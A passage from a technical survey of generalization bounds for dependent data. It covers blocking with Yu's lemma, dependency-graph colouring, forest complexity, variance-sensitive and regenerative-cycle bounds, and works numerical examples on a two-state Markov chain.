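where κ and β depend on the chain. At fixed confidence, u has to grow like ln ln n, so the deviation is of order (ln n)(ln ln n)/n. This is close to the rate 1/n for independent examples. The bound measures the distance from θ itself, so it includes the bias from nearby pairs, and the chain may start from any distribution. For a kernel that is not degenerate, the linear part adds a deviation of order 1/√n.

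The two-state machine satisfies both conditions, but they exclude more chains than the examples in *Three rates of convergence or separation via U-statistics in a dependent framework* suggest. The paper gives the independent Hastings sampler on a bounded continuous space as an example. This sampler stays where it is when it rejects a proposal, so the distribution ν would need positive probability at uncountably many points, which is impossible. The sampler therefore violates the second condition unless it accepts practically every proposal. The paper also cites an autoregressive process on the whole real line with normal noise, but this process can take arbitrarily long to return from a distant starting point, so it is not uniformly ergodic.

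The same paper applies these tools to the learner mentioned earlier, which updates its model as data arrive and which the analysis tests after a gap of b_n steps. For a pairwise loss, each test pairs the current example with every example that the model had already seen, and b_n is a multiple of ln n. For the two-state machine and n = 100,000, one permitted choice is 218 steps. The chain must be reversible and uniformly ergodic, and the loss must be Lipschitz in the model's output. Suppose that covering the class of models to accuracy ε takes a number of models whose logarithm grows like ε^(−s). The average test loss then differs from the average risk of the models by an amount of order

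(ln n)(ln ln n)/n^(1/(2+s)).

Selecting a single good model from the sequence also requires the second condition on the chain, and the factor ln ln n becomes ln n. Even for small s, these rates only approach 1/√n, so they do not extend the fast rates for independent examples to Markov chains. The constants also make the result useful only for very large n. For the two-state machine, the bound on the probability of an error of 0.1 is below 1 only if n exceeds 10^15.

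## Reduction to independent data by blocks and dependency graphs

Hoeffding's device for pairs splits a sum of dependent terms into groups of independent ones and applies a classical inequality to the groups. The same strategy works when the examples themselves are dependent, and it is the main alternative to variance arguments. In a time series, the groups are made of stretches far enough apart to be nearly independent. If only certain known examples depend on each other, colouring the dependency graph produces groups that are exactly independent. Symmetrisation can again be used in both cases, so the reduction also bounds the expected value of the largest gap, which a variance inequality generally does not.

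### Replacing blocks by independent copies

Cut n = 2aμ observations into 2μ blocks of length a and keep every second block. Consecutive kept blocks are then a steps apart. The technique goes back to Bernstein in 1927, and its usual modern form is a lemma that Bin Yu published in 1994. Let f be a function of the μ kept blocks with values between 0 and 1. Replace the blocks by independent ones, each with the same internal distribution as before. The expected value of f then changes by at most

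(μ − 1) β(a).

The proof replaces one block at a time, starting with the last. By the definition of β(a), making the last block independent of the earlier ones changes the expected value of f by at most β(a). The same holds for each earlier block except the first, which needs no replacement, so there are μ − 1 steps. If f is 1 when an event occurs and 0 otherwise, the lemma compares the probabilities of that event under the two distributions.

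Mohri and Rostamizadeh use Yu's lemma to prove a uniform convergence theorem in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*. The largest gap on the whole sample is at most the average of the largest gaps on the odd and the even blocks, so if it exceeds ε, at least one of those two gaps does too. The two halves have the same distribution, so by a union bound the probability of this is at most twice the probability that the largest gap on one half exceeds ε. Yu's lemma then allows the blocks of that half to be replaced with independent ones.

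The classical argument then applies, with blocks in place of examples. Changing one block moves the largest gap by at most 1/μ, so McDiarmid's inequality bounds its fluctuations around its expected value. To bound the expected value, the proof swaps whole blocks between the real and the ghost sample, which leaves the joint distribution unchanged because the blocks are independent. This produces a maximum over models of a signed sum of block averages. That maximum is at most the average, over the a positions in a block, of the corresponding maximum for single examples. Each position has μ independent examples, one from each block.

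Write Rad(μ) for the expected Rademacher complexity of the class on μ independent examples. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R_n(h) + 2 Rad(μ) + √(ln(2/δ′)/(2μ)), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a).

The theorem requires δ′ to be positive, so it gives no bound for the slowly switching machine that served as a counterexample to bounds without a mixing term. That machine's β(a) is close to 1/2 for every usable a.

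### The price for the two-state machine

The two-state machine has β(a) = 0.9^a/2. Suppose the analyst has 100,000 observations and allows the replacement to use up at most 0.005 of δ. The shortest permitted block then depends on how many times the proof uses Yu's lemma.

| Coupling cost | Block length a | Usable blocks μ |
|---|---|---|
| (μ − 1)β(a), one replacement | 103 | 485 |
| 2(μ − 1)β(a), the theorem above | 109 | 458 |
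| 4(μ − 1)β(a), with complexity measured on the sample | 115 | 434 |

The last row is for a version of the theorem in which the analyst computes the Rademacher complexity from μ observations spaced 2a apart. This removes an unknown quantity from the bound but triples the square-root term.

With 458 blocks and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.064. Longer blocks reduce the coupling error but leave fewer blocks. The best length here is about 100, which lowers the square-root term only to 0.063. At 89, the shortest length for which δ′ is positive, it rises to 0.077. Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models*, nevertheless recommend the shortest permitted blocks in many cases. Their model classes have p parameters of B bits each, and therefore at most 2^(Bp) models, so the union bound adds Bp ln 2 to the logarithm. When that term is large,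 a small δ′ matters much less than the number of blocks.

The effective sample size of the constant model on the same data was about 5,260, or 11.5 times the 458 blocks. There are two reasons for this gap. The guarantee uses only half of the blocks, although the empirical risk uses all of them. McDiarmid's inequality also allows for a block average with a variance of 0.25, the maximum for a quantity between 0 and 1. The constant model's average loss over 109 steps has a variance of only 0.04, because the machine usually changes state several times in that period. Multiplying the two effects gives a factor of about 12.6, which is slightly more than 11.5 because neighbouring blocks are correlated.

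But the figure of 5,260 describes only the variance of one average, the empirical risk of the constant model. It does not bound the largest gap over a class or the probability of rare large errors. The 458 blocks support an exponential bound that holds for every model at once. At a high confidence level such as δ = 10⁻⁶, blocks of length 191 leave 261 usable blocks and give a margin of 0.17. Chebyshev's inequality with the exact variance gives a margin of 6.9, which is useless for losses between 0 and 1.

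At 95% confidence, Paulin's margin of 0.033 is smaller than the block theorem's, but it bounds only how far the largest gap is from its expected value. The block theorem also bounds the expected value itself, for any class whose Rademacher complexity on independent data is known.

Slow mixing requires much longer blocks. If β(k) = k^(−r), keeping the coupling error fixed means using blocks of length proportional to n^(1/(r+1)), which leaves a number of blocks proportional to n^(r/(r+1)). With r = 2, 100,000 observations and a coupling error of 0.005, each block contains about 271 observations and about 184 blocks are usable. For r = 2, the margin shrinks as n^(−1/3), although the variance of a fixed model's empirical risk still falls as 1/n because covariances of order k^(−2) have a finite sum.

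### Blocks and algorithmic stability

For a stable algorithm, the function of interest is the gap of the trained model, which does not split into a gap on odd blocks and a gap on even blocks because the model depends on the entire sample. In their work on stability, Mohri and Rostamizadeh use blocks of unequal length. They keep μ long blocks of length a and drop the short blocks of length b between them, so that (a + b)μ = n.

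Dropping μb examples changes the gap of a γ-stable algorithm by at most μb(1/n + 2γ). Yu's lemma makes the remaining blocks independent at a cost of (μ − 1)β(b). On independent blocks the classical exchange argument works again, but it exchanges a whole block, so the expected gap is at most aγ instead of γ. McDiarmid's inequality then adds

(2aγ + 1/μ) √(μ ln(1/δ′)/2), where δ′ = δ − (μ − 1)β(b).

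Many regularised methods have γ of order 1/n. For example, a support vector machine with regularisation strength λ and a kernel bounded by κ² has γ ≤ κ²/(λn). If mixing is exponential, balancing the terms gives a gap of order n^(−1/3), up to logarithms. The published theorem uses a weaker exponent in McDiarmid's inequality and gives n^(−1/4) at best.

φ-mixing allows a better bound, because a version of McDiarmid's inequality then applies to the dependent sample directly. Blocks are needed only for the expected gap, where the proof deletes b points around the exchanged example. For the stationary risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

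(6b + 1)γ + 3β(b) + (1 + 2Σφ(k))(1 + 2γn) √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The learner that predicts each state of the two-state machine with the mean of the observed states has γ = 2/n. For 100,000 steps, δ = 0.05 and b = 68, the bound is about 0.22. The version with unequal blocks gives about 1 even with the best choice of lengths, which is uninformative. The true expected gap is about 0.0001.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh state their φ-mixing theorem for the next-step risk, and in that form it is false. The constant model is a counterexample. It ignores the data, so γ = 0, and for 100,000 steps the theorem would put its next-step risk within 0.05 of the empirical risk with more than 98% confidence, but the two differ by about 0.45. The error arises because the proof applies a lemma about risks averaged over samples to each sample separately. Changing the last observed state can move the next-step risk by 0.9,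 however stable the algorithm is.

### Cheaper reductions and their conditions

The simplest improvement is to keep single points instead of blocks. Metakalard and colleagues select every a-th observation, which gives n/a nearly independent points, twice the number of blocks of length a. For the two-state machine with a = 109, the coupling term stays just below 0.005 and 917 points remain. The square-root term for the largest gap falls from 0.064 to 0.041, even though the analyst discards more than 99% of the data. However, the bound now uses the empirical risk on the selected points.

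The paper's example is the process Y_t = 0.5Y_{t−1} + noise with 200,000 observations and a squared loss of at most 36. The empirical risk is just under 1. For blocks of length 21, the block theorem bounds the risk by 4.7, and the theorem for spaced points bounds it by 1.8. Much of this improvement comes from an inequality that uses the small variance of the losses, which is easier to control for single points than for blocks. The paper's printed definition of β(k) is that of the weaker coefficient α(k), but Yu's lemma requires β(k) as defined here.

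Abélès, Clerico and Neu reduce the problem to a game of online learning with delayed feedback. At each time t, an imaginary player chooses a probability distribution over models, using only the examples up to time t − d. The player's gain is the average, under this distribution, of R(h) − ℓ(h, Z_t). Because of the delay, its expected value given what the player knows is at most φ(d). The gap of the trained model equals the player's average gain plus the player's regret, the amount by which always choosing the trained model would have done better. Good strategies for the delayed game have an average regret of order

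√(d · KL/n),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learning algorithm's distribution over models and a distribution fixed in advance.

The dependence term φ(d) now enters the gap once, instead of using up part of δ once for every block. In the two-state machine, a delay of 44 steps makes it less than 0.005, and n/d is about 2,270. The extra condition is that the divergence must be small, and it is at most ln M for a class of M models with a uniform initial distribution. For a continuous class, the algorithm must randomise its output, because the divergence is infinite if the algorithm always returns a single model that has probability zero under the initial distribution.

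Heavy-tailed data need a different extension, since Yu's lemma in the form above requires bounded functions. Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh (2026), in *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data*, combine coupling with generic chaining, Talagrand's method of bounding a maximum over a class through successively finer partitions of it. They impose two conditions:

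- For any two models, the difference between their losses has tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−x^α) for some α > 0, on a scale proportional to the distance between the models.
- If a coupled copy replaces an observation, the expected value of the largest change in any model's loss is at most the typical distance between the two observations. These distances must also have enough finite moments.

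In regression, the risk of the model with the lowest empirical risk then approaches the best risk in the class at the classical rate, with a smaller number m in place of n. This covers a broad class of nonlinear models, including neural networks with one hidden layer. Amorino and colleagues call m the effective sample size, but they mean a number of nearly independent observations that the analyst chooses, rather than a ratio of variances. A larger m improves the main term but leaves fewer steps, about n/m, for the dependence to decay. The result relaxes the assumptions about the losses, but the sample size in the rate is still m rather than n.

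Two other approaches avoid dividing n by the mixing time. In "Learning with little mixing", Ziemann and Tu (2022) study least squares, assuming that the class contains the true regression function and that the noise has mean zero given the past. The error then depends on a sum of products, each multiplying a noise term by the difference between a model and the true function at that time. These products are uncorrelated however slowly the inputs mix, much as the persistence model's errors are uncorrelated although the machine's states are not. Mixing affects only how many observations the learner needs before the fast rate sets in. A further condition bounds the fourth moment of the difference between a model and the true function in terms of its second moment, which limits how far the difference can be concentrated on rare inputs that the sample may miss.

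The bound that Maurer proves in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* also applies to misspecified models, but it replaces the average training loss by the largest one. Let the losses lie between 0 and 1 and change by at most L per unit of distance, and let no two points be more than D apart. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of every such model is at most the sum of four terms:

- the largest loss on the first n − τ observations
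- 2L times the average distance from an observation to the nearest one at least τ steps earlier
- φ(τ)
- LD e ln(1/δ)/(n − τ), where e is the base of natural logarithms.

The proof compares a new point with observation k, given only the observations at least τ steps earlier. This comparison adds φ(τ) to the bound. If observation k lies close to one of those earlier points, no model's loss can be much larger at observation k than at that earlier point. The second term measures how often none of those points is close, and the analyst can compute it from the data. The factor of 2 and the last term allow for the difference between observed distances and their conditional expectations.

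The mixing time enters the bound only through τ, which contributes an added term rather than multiplying the main error. Suppose the examples in some task are the states of the two-state machine, at distance 1 from each other, and a model has zero loss on the first n − τ of n = 100,000 observations. With τ = 88 and δ = 0.05, the bound puts the model's risk below 0.002. The bound is useless for the constant model, whose largest training loss is 1. Maurer gives a way to exclude a small fraction of outliers, but the method is meant for models with almost no training error. The data must also be essentially low-dimensional, since in high dimensions most new points are far from all earlier ones.

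### Colouring a dependency graph

The block method requires a bound on the strength of the dependence at each lag, which the analyst must know or estimate. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, argue that it is often easier to determine which examples depend on each other at all. A dependency graph has one vertex per example, and any two disjoint sets of examples with no edge between them must be independent. Joining only the dependent pairs may not satisfy this condition. For example, the 1,023 parities of ten coin tosses are pairwise independent but not jointly independent, so a graph without edges is not a dependency graph for them.

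On a street of houses, for instance, each price may depend on local influences within q houses on either side. If the influences are independent and an example consists of a price and the influences that determine it, examples more than 2q houses apart are independent. For q = 2, colouring the houses with five colours in rotation puts houses of the same colour at least five apart, so their examples are independent.

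Svante Janson extended Hoeffding's inequality to such data in 2004. For n losses between 0 and 1, the probability that their mean exceeds its expectation by t or more is at most

exp(−2nt²/χ_f),

where χ_f is the fractional chromatic number of the dependency graph. The data count as n/χ_f independent examples, so 10,000 houses count as at least 2,000. The number χ_f is never larger than the number of colours in an ordinary colouring, and it is at most Δ + 1 if no example has more than Δ neighbours.

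χ_f is the smallest possible total weight when sets of mutually non-adjacent vertices are weighted so that the sets containing any given vertex have total weight 1. For example, a cycle of five vertices needs three colours. It has five pairs of non-adjacent vertices, and each vertex belongs to two of them, so giving each pair a weight of 1/2 yields χ_f = 5/2. The five losses on this cycle therefore count as two independent examples, rather than the 5/3 obtained with three colours.

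Janson's proof writes the sum of all losses as a weighted sum of the sums over these independent sets. As in Hoeffding's device for pairs, Jensen's inequality then lets the proof treat each set separately with the classical argument. Dependence between different sets does no harm. There is no counterpart to the coupling cost, because the independence within each set is exact. (Sharper versions use the variance of the losses instead of their range.)

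As with disjoint pairs, the argument also covers the largest gap over a class, because the ghost sample and the random swaps work within each set. As Zhang and Amini report, with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R_n(h) + 2 Rad_f + √(χ_f ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Rad_f is a weighted average of the Rademacher complexities of the class on the independent sets. For linear models with weight vectors of length at most B and inputs of length at most Γ, the complexity of the class itself is at most BΓ√(χ_f/n). This is again the classical value with n/χ_f examples.

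The dependency graph is different from the network through which examples influence each other. In an Ising model on a connected friendship network, two people who are not friends are independent given everyone else, but they are still dependent without that conditioning, because influence passes through the people between them. The dependency graph is therefore complete, χ_f equals n, and the colouring bound is vacuous, even if Dobrushin's condition holds and gives a good variance bound. The same happens with the two-state machine, whose states are not exactly independent at any lag.

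### Pairs as a colouring problem

Averages over pairs fit this method well. For n independent examples, the graph has a vertex for every pair and an edge between two pairs that share an example. An independent set in this graph is a set of disjoint pairs, called a matching. If n is even, the standard schedule for a round-robin tournament splits all n(n − 1)/2 pairs into n − 1 matchings of n/2 pairs each.

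For n = 6, a possible opening round is 6–1, 2–5, 3–4. The next round leaves 6 in place and raises every other number by one, with 5 becoming 1, which gives 6–2, 3–1, 4–5. After five rounds every pair has occurred exactly once. No weighting of matchings can do better, because a matching contains at most n/2 pairs and the total weight must therefore be at least n − 1. So χ_f = n − 1, and the number of independent pairs in Janson's bound is

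(n(n − 1)/2)/(n − 1) = n/2.

A round-robin tournament covers all pairs of the n examples in n − 1 rounds of n/2 disjoint pairs if n is even. If n is odd, it takes n rounds of (n − 1)/2 disjoint pairs, with one example left out of each round. Colouring the pairs by round thus recovers Hoeffding's inequality for U-statistics, including its constant. Hoeffding instead averaged over all n! orders of the examples.

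Ranking often uses only pairs of one positive and one negative item. With m₊ positives and m₋ negatives, each round can match every item in the smaller group with a different item in the larger one. Zhang and Amini show that χ_f is the larger of m₊ and m₋, so the m₊m₋ pairs count as min(m₊, m₋) independent ones, and adding items to the larger group does not improve the bound. For a search engine with 100 relevant and 10,000 irrelevant documents, the million pairs count as 100, and the one-sided margin at 95% confidence for a fixed scoring rule is 0.12.

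### Forest complexity

The colouring argument needs a function that splits into parts, each of which depends on a single independent set. The gap of a trained model does not split in this way, because the model depends on all the examples together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds*, prove an inequality for general functions with sensitivity constants c_i. If the dependency graph is a tree, then

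P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(c_min² + Σ (c_i + c_j)²)),

where the sum runs over the edges and c_min is the smallest of the constants.

The proof roots the tree at a vertex with the smallest constant and reveals each example before its parent. When example i is revealed, its parent j is the only unrevealed example adjacent to i or its descendants. One can therefore couple the continuations for any two values of example i so that they differ only in examples i and j, and the conditional expectation of f shifts by at most c_i + c_j. This is the coupling method for Markov chains, with a disagreement that lasts only one further step.

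For a general graph, the proof merges vertices into groups until the graph of groups is a forest, a collection of separate trees. It then treats each group as one variable. The forest complexity Λ is the smallest value, over all such groupings, of a sum with two kinds of terms: for each edge between groups, the square of the number of examples in the two groups together, and for each tree, the square of the size of its smallest group. If all sensitivity constants equal c, the bound is

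exp(−2t²/(Λc²)).

Independent examples have Λ = n, which gives McDiarmid's inequality. For a function with c = 1/n, the data count as n²/Λ independent examples.

If the dependency graph is a tree, Λ ≤ 4n − 3, so the n examples count as slightly more than n/4 independent ones. Janson's bound counts them as n/2, but it only applies to averages and other functions that split. If examples in a sequence are independent whenever they are more than m steps apart, groups of m successive examples form a chain, and Λ ≤ 4mn. The 10,000 houses with q = 2 have m = 4, so they count as at least 625 independent examples, compared with 2,000 under Janson's bound for averages.

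Merging can reduce the effective sample size far more than this. On a square grid of 100 by 100 examples with edges between neighbours, Zhang and colleagues merge each diagonal into one group. The forest complexity is then at most about 2.7 million, and the 10,000 examples count as about 37 independent ones. The same grid needs only two colours, as on a chessboard, so for averages the examples count as 5,000.

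The stability bound combines this inequality with a simple argument for the expected gap. Here γ is the most that deleting one example can change the trained model's loss at any point, for samples of between n − Δ and n examples. Delete example i and all its neighbours, at most Δ + 1 examples in total. The model trained on the rest is independent of example i, so its expected loss there equals its expected loss on a fresh example. The deletions change each of these two losses by at most (Δ + 1)γ. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of the trained model is therefore at most

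2(Δ + 1)γ + (4γ + 1/n) √(Λ ln(1/δ)/2).

For the 10,000 houses with q = 2, each example has at most eight neighbours. If γ = 1/n and δ = 0.05, the term for the expected gap is 0.0018 and the fluctuation term is 0.24, compared with 0.06 for independent examples.

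## Bounds that use a variance estimated from the dependent sample

Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities depend only on the range of the losses. The persistence model for the two-state machine errs in 5% of steps, so its losses have variance 0.0475, but Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of 1/4. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance σ². For n independent losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

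|R(h) − R_n(h)| ≤ √(2σ² ln(2/δ)/n) + ln(2/δ)/(3n).

The second term reflects the range of the losses and shrinks as 1/n, so the variance term dominates for large n. The persistence model's errors at different times are independent, so the inequality applies directly. For 100,000 steps and δ = 0.05, it gives a margin of 0.0019, compared with 0.0043 from Hoeffding's inequality.

In practice σ² is unknown. Maurer and Pontil showed in 2009 that for independent losses the sample variance can replace it if the range term is made somewhat larger. The resulting bound is an empirical Bernstein inequality, and its margin here is 0.0021. With dependent losses, we must first decide which variance to estimate.

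### Four variances for one model

The variance of a single loss, σ², does not reflect dependence. The conditional variance is the average variance of the next loss given the past. The long-run variance is the limit of n Var(R_n(h)), which equals σ²(1 + 2 Σ ρ_k) and so includes the covariances at every lag. A worst-case proxy, such as Paulin's constant D, is a number that, divided by n, bounds the variance of the empirical risk for every loss with the same range.

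| Two-state machine | Constant model | Persistence model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a single loss | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Conditional variance | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Long-run variance | 4.75 | 0.0475 |
| Worst-case proxy (Paulin) | 14.75 | 59 |

The proxy is larger for the persistence model because each state enters two of its losses. The gap between the empirical risk and the stationary risk depends on the long-run variance, so using the variance of a single loss in Bernstein's inequality would make the leading term for the constant model 4.4 times too small.

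The variance of a single loss can still lead a valid bound if another factor pays for the dependence. Ralaivola and Amini (2015), in *Entropy-Based Concentration Inequalities for Dependent Variables*, combine it with the colouring of a dependency graph. For one model, their inequality puts the gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, below

√(25χ_f σ² ln(1/δ)/(8n)) + 25χ_f ln(1/δ)/(48n),

where χ_f is the fractional chromatic number. For a model that errs on 5% of the 10,000 houses, with five colours and δ = 0.05, this is 0.016, compared with 0.027 from Janson's inequality. The same theorem covers the largest gap over a class, with a variance term that grows with the expected largest gap. This makes fast rates possible for models with small variance. The variance in the theorem is the true one, though, and Ralaivola and Amini do not estimate it. Their graph also joins only dependent pairs of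 examples, which is not enough, as the parities of coin tosses showed.

### Estimating the long-run variance from one path

The obvious variance estimate, the sum of the sample autocovariances at all lags, is always zero. It is proportional to the square of the sum of the deviations from the sample mean, and those deviations sum to zero. The analyst therefore has to stop the sum at some lag, or cut the path into blocks and measure how much the block averages vary.

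Choosing a block length means trading bias against random error. For the constant model, blocks of 20 steps underestimate the long-run variance by 42% because they miss the covariances between blocks. Blocks of 1,000 steps underestimate it by only 1%, but 100,000 observations contain just 100 such blocks, so the estimate has a random error of about 14%. The best length depends on how quickly the correlations fade, which the analyst does not know. In *Minimax Optimality and Spectral Routing for Majority-Vote Ensembles under Markov Dependence*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) describe the same trade-off for bagging, which trains many classifiers on resampled data and combines their predictions by vote. Blocks that are short compared with the mixing time leave correlations between blocks, and overly long blocks waste data.

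No choice of block length helps if the path is too short to show the dependence. Suppose the machine starts in A and switches with probability one in a million. With probability 90% it stays in A for all 100,000 steps, so every loss of the constant model is the same and every estimate of its variance is zero, although the long-run variance is about 250,000. A bound on the stationary risk that holds for finite samples therefore needs information from outside the path, and the methods below differ in what information they require.

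### Block averages and a known mixing coefficient

*An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications* (Mirzaei, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) bounds the distance between an average of observed vectors and its expected value. The bound requires the mixing coefficient β(τ) at one lag τ. The vectors lie in a Hilbert space, which is a vector space with an inner product and possibly infinite dimension. A single loss is the one-dimensional case.

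The method cuts the n observations into 2m blocks of length τ and treats the odd and even blocks separately, as in Yu's lemma. Let V be the variance of a block average, c a bound on the length of the vectors, and δ′ = δ − 2(m − 1)β(τ). With L = ln(2/δ′), the proof gives a margin of

(1 + √(2L)) √(2τV/n) + 8τcL/(3n).

(The printed theorem has the smaller factor √(1 + 2L), which does not follow from the inequality in its proof sketch.) The product τV approaches the long-run variance as the blocks get longer, so the leading term uses the right variance up to a constant. The block length multiplies only the range term.

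To make the bound empirical, Mirzaei and colleagues replace V by an estimate from the same path. Yu's lemma compares probabilities of events, and the margin itself is now random. The lemma still applies because they compute one part of the margin from the odd blocks alone and the other from the even blocks alone. There are two estimates:

- The average squared length of the block averages works for non-stationary processes too, but it overestimates V unless the vectors have mean zero.
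- For stationary processes, subtracting the average inner product of different blocks in the same half removes this bias. The range term becomes about twice as large.

For the constant model, we subtract 1/2 from every loss, so that c = 1/2, and take τ = 109. With the true V, the margin over 100,000 steps is 0.040 at 95% confidence. It is typically about 0.063 with the first estimate and 0.091 with the second. Most of the increase over the margin with the true V comes from the range term. The first estimate benefits from the model's risk being exactly 1/2.

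The persistence model should benefit most from a variance-sensitive bound. With the second estimate, the leading term of its bound is 0.004, but the range term is 0.054. The leading term exceeds the range term only after tens of millions of steps. Until then, the margin shrinks almost as fast as 1/n.

Mirzaei and colleagues observed this faster rate in simulations where they estimated covariances of features of an autoregressive process. For moderate samples, their empirical bounds fell at a rate close to 1/n and were well below bounds that assume the largest possible variance. They also extended the inequality to the risk of models that forecast a dynamical system. They trained 16 such models on simulated motion of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, and the model with the lowest bound was among the best forecasters. That comparison used an estimate of the mixing coefficient from earlier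 studies of the molecule. Like the earlier block theorem, the inequality gives no bound for the machine that almost never switches.

### Cycles between regeneration times

A process is regenerative if it restarts at random times, independently of its past and with the same distribution each time. For example, a Markov chain with finitely many states regenerates whenever it returns to a chosen state. The stretches between regenerations, called cycles, are exactly independent, so they can serve as blocks without a choice of block length or a coupling error.

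In October 2026, Banerjee and Alquier proved a Bernstein-type inequality that uses the observed cycle lengths. Let Δ_j be the length of cycle j and L_j the total loss in it. The difference

ξ_j = Δ_j R(h) − L_j

has expected value zero, because the stationary risk equals the expected loss in a cycle divided by the expected length of a cycle. For losses between 0 and 1, ξ_j is at most Δ_j in absolute value. Cycles can be arbitrarily long, so the proof sets ξ_j to zero when the cycle is longer than some limit u. This shifts the expected value by at most

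β_u = E[Δ_1; Δ_1 > u],

the expected length of a cycle when only cycles longer than u count.

The proof then uses the identity exp(a − v(a)) = 1 + a, where v(a) = a − ln(1 + a). For a = sξ_j with a small s > 0, the right side is linear in ξ_j, so its expected value depends only on the mean of the truncated ξ_j and is at most 1 + sβ_u. Multiplying these factors over the cycles gives an exponential bound. The terms v(sξ_j) serve as the variance term, and the cycle lengths bound them, so no separate variance has to be estimated. The number of cycles in n steps is random, so the proof stops at the first cycle that ends after time n.

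Let D be the total length of the completed cycles, H the sum of the squared lengths of those no longer than u, and T the total length of the others. Let M be the number of completed cycles plus one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss over the completed cycles differs from the stationary risk by at most

[3√(H ln(J/δ)) + 2u(ln(J/δ) + 1) + T + Mβ_u] / D,

where J is a little more than 2 log₂(n/u). Everything except β_u is observable or chosen in advance.

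In the two-state machine, a cycle runs from one visit to A to the next. Its mean length is 2 and its mean squared length is 42, so H is about 21n. With 100,000 steps, u = 200 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.135, of which the unobserved term contributes only 0.0002. Much of the margin comes from the factor 3 and from J, which the bound needs because its parameter is tuned on the data. An analyst who happened to fix the best tuning parameter in advance would get a margin of about 0.044.

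The 21 in H is a worst-case proxy, since cycle lengths are the same whichever model the analyst evaluates. The long-run variance is 4.75 for the constant model and 0.0475 for the persistence model. The persistence model's variance is over 400 times smaller than the proxy, but this does not reduce its margin.

The term β_u uses information from outside the path. If the probability of a cycle longer than t falls exponentially in t, a limit u of order ln n makes the term negligible. If that probability falls as t^(−α) with 1 < α < 2, the term can be as large as the leading one. For the machine that almost never switches, all observed cycles have length 1 and the data look independent. But β_u is about 1, so the full bound is useless, as it should be, whereas a bound without β_u would be tight but wrong.

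Some processes that are not Markov chains also regenerate. Banerjee and Alquier give the example of a queue in which each customer needs two time slots of service. The queue length alone is not a Markov chain, because it does not show whether the current customer is half served, but the process starts afresh whenever the queue is empty. For a chain on a continuous space that never returns to exactly the same state, one can construct artificial regeneration times, but the analyst must know or estimate a lower bound on the transition probabilities from some set of states.

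### Learning and optimality with regenerative data

A PAC-Bayes bound extends the bound for one model to learning. It applies to a classifier drawn at random from a distribution ρ over models. The main added term is the KL divergence between ρ and a distribution μ fixed in advance. The bound holds for all ρ at once, so the learner may choose ρ after seeing the data.

The unobserved term is the same for every ρ, so a learner can minimise the bound without knowing that term. The best ρ weights each model in proportion to its weight under μ times exp(−λS/n), where S is the model's total loss over the completed cycles and λ is a tuning parameter that the learner can also choose from the data. Suppose long cycles are exponentially rare, and μ gives probability at least cε^d to the models whose risk is within ε of the best. The expected risk of the random classifier then exceeds the best risk by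 an amount of order √(d ln n/n), as for independent data. The learner does not need to know c, d or how rare long cycles are, but calculating a numerical value for the guarantee still requires a value for β_u.

Banerjee and Alquier also prove that their bound has the best possible order. If m is the mean cycle length, no estimator can have a worst-case error smaller than order √(m/n), even if it knows m, and their average over completed cycles achieves this order. The lower limit is plausible because a process that repeats each coin toss m times provides only n/m tosses. The claim concerns processes for which

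E[Δ_1^(2+ε)] ≤ C m^(2+ε)

with fixed C and ε > 0, and the constants are far apart: at δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the upper bound is about 25,000 times the lower one. The constant C can also hide most of the dependence. The two-state machine has m = 2 however rarely it switches, which suggests an effective sample size of order n/2. But C must be at least 10.5 at a switching probability of 0.05 and at least 100 at 0.005.

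The same cycles give an estimate of the long-run variance itself. We subtract each cycle's length times the average loss from the cycle's total loss, square the differences, sum them and divide by D. The estimate uses the model's own losses, so it tends to 4.75 for the constant model and 0.0475 for the persistence model. The error divided by its estimated standard deviation is approximately standard normal, which gives a 95% margin of 0.0135 for the constant model. This is a tenth of the finite-sample margin, but its coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of long paths.

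### Chains with infinite memory

In many processes the next observation depends on the whole past, and there may be no regeneration times to observe. Alquier and Doukhan (2026), in *Empirical concentration for chains with infinite memory*, measure the influence of each lag. For finitely many possible values, let d_j be the most that changing the observation j steps back can change the distribution of the next one, in total variation distance. If these numbers sum to less than 1, write κ = 1 − Σ d_j. For any function with sensitivity constants c_i, with probability at least 1 − δ,

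|f − E[f]| ≤ (1/κ) √(½ Σ c_i² ln(2/δ)).

This is McDiarmid's inequality with an extra factor of 1/κ. It is a worst-case proxy and does not use the variance of the losses. The two-state machine has d_1 = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, so the margin for the constant model is 0.043, which is also what the coupling matrix gives.

The new step is estimating κ from a single path. For each context of K consecutive observations, the method counts which values come next, then compares contexts that differ in one position. K can be the square root of ln n, rounded down, which is 3 for 100,000 observations and reaches 4 only at about nine million. Alquier and Doukhan then divide the estimate of κ by a fixed factor slightly above 1 for safety. They assume that every value has at least some minimum probability after any past, and that the influence of distant lags fades fast enough, but the analyst need not know the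 minimum probability or how fast the influence fades.

The estimate is usually conservative, because taking the largest observed difference makes random errors look like influence. In the two-state machine, the context A, B, A occurs only about 125 times in 100,000 steps. A rough calculation puts the estimate of κ near 0.035 instead of 0.1, which gives a margin near 0.12.

The confidence statement holds only above some sample size that depends on the unknown process, so a user cannot check whether a given path is long enough. For long paths, the empirical margin exceeds the theoretical one only by the safety factor.

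### Centring each loss by its conditional expectation

One can avoid assumptions about mixing by changing the risk. Subtract from each loss its conditional expectation given the past:

X_t = ℓ(h, Z_t) − E[ℓ(h, Z_t) | Z_1, …, Z_{t−1}].

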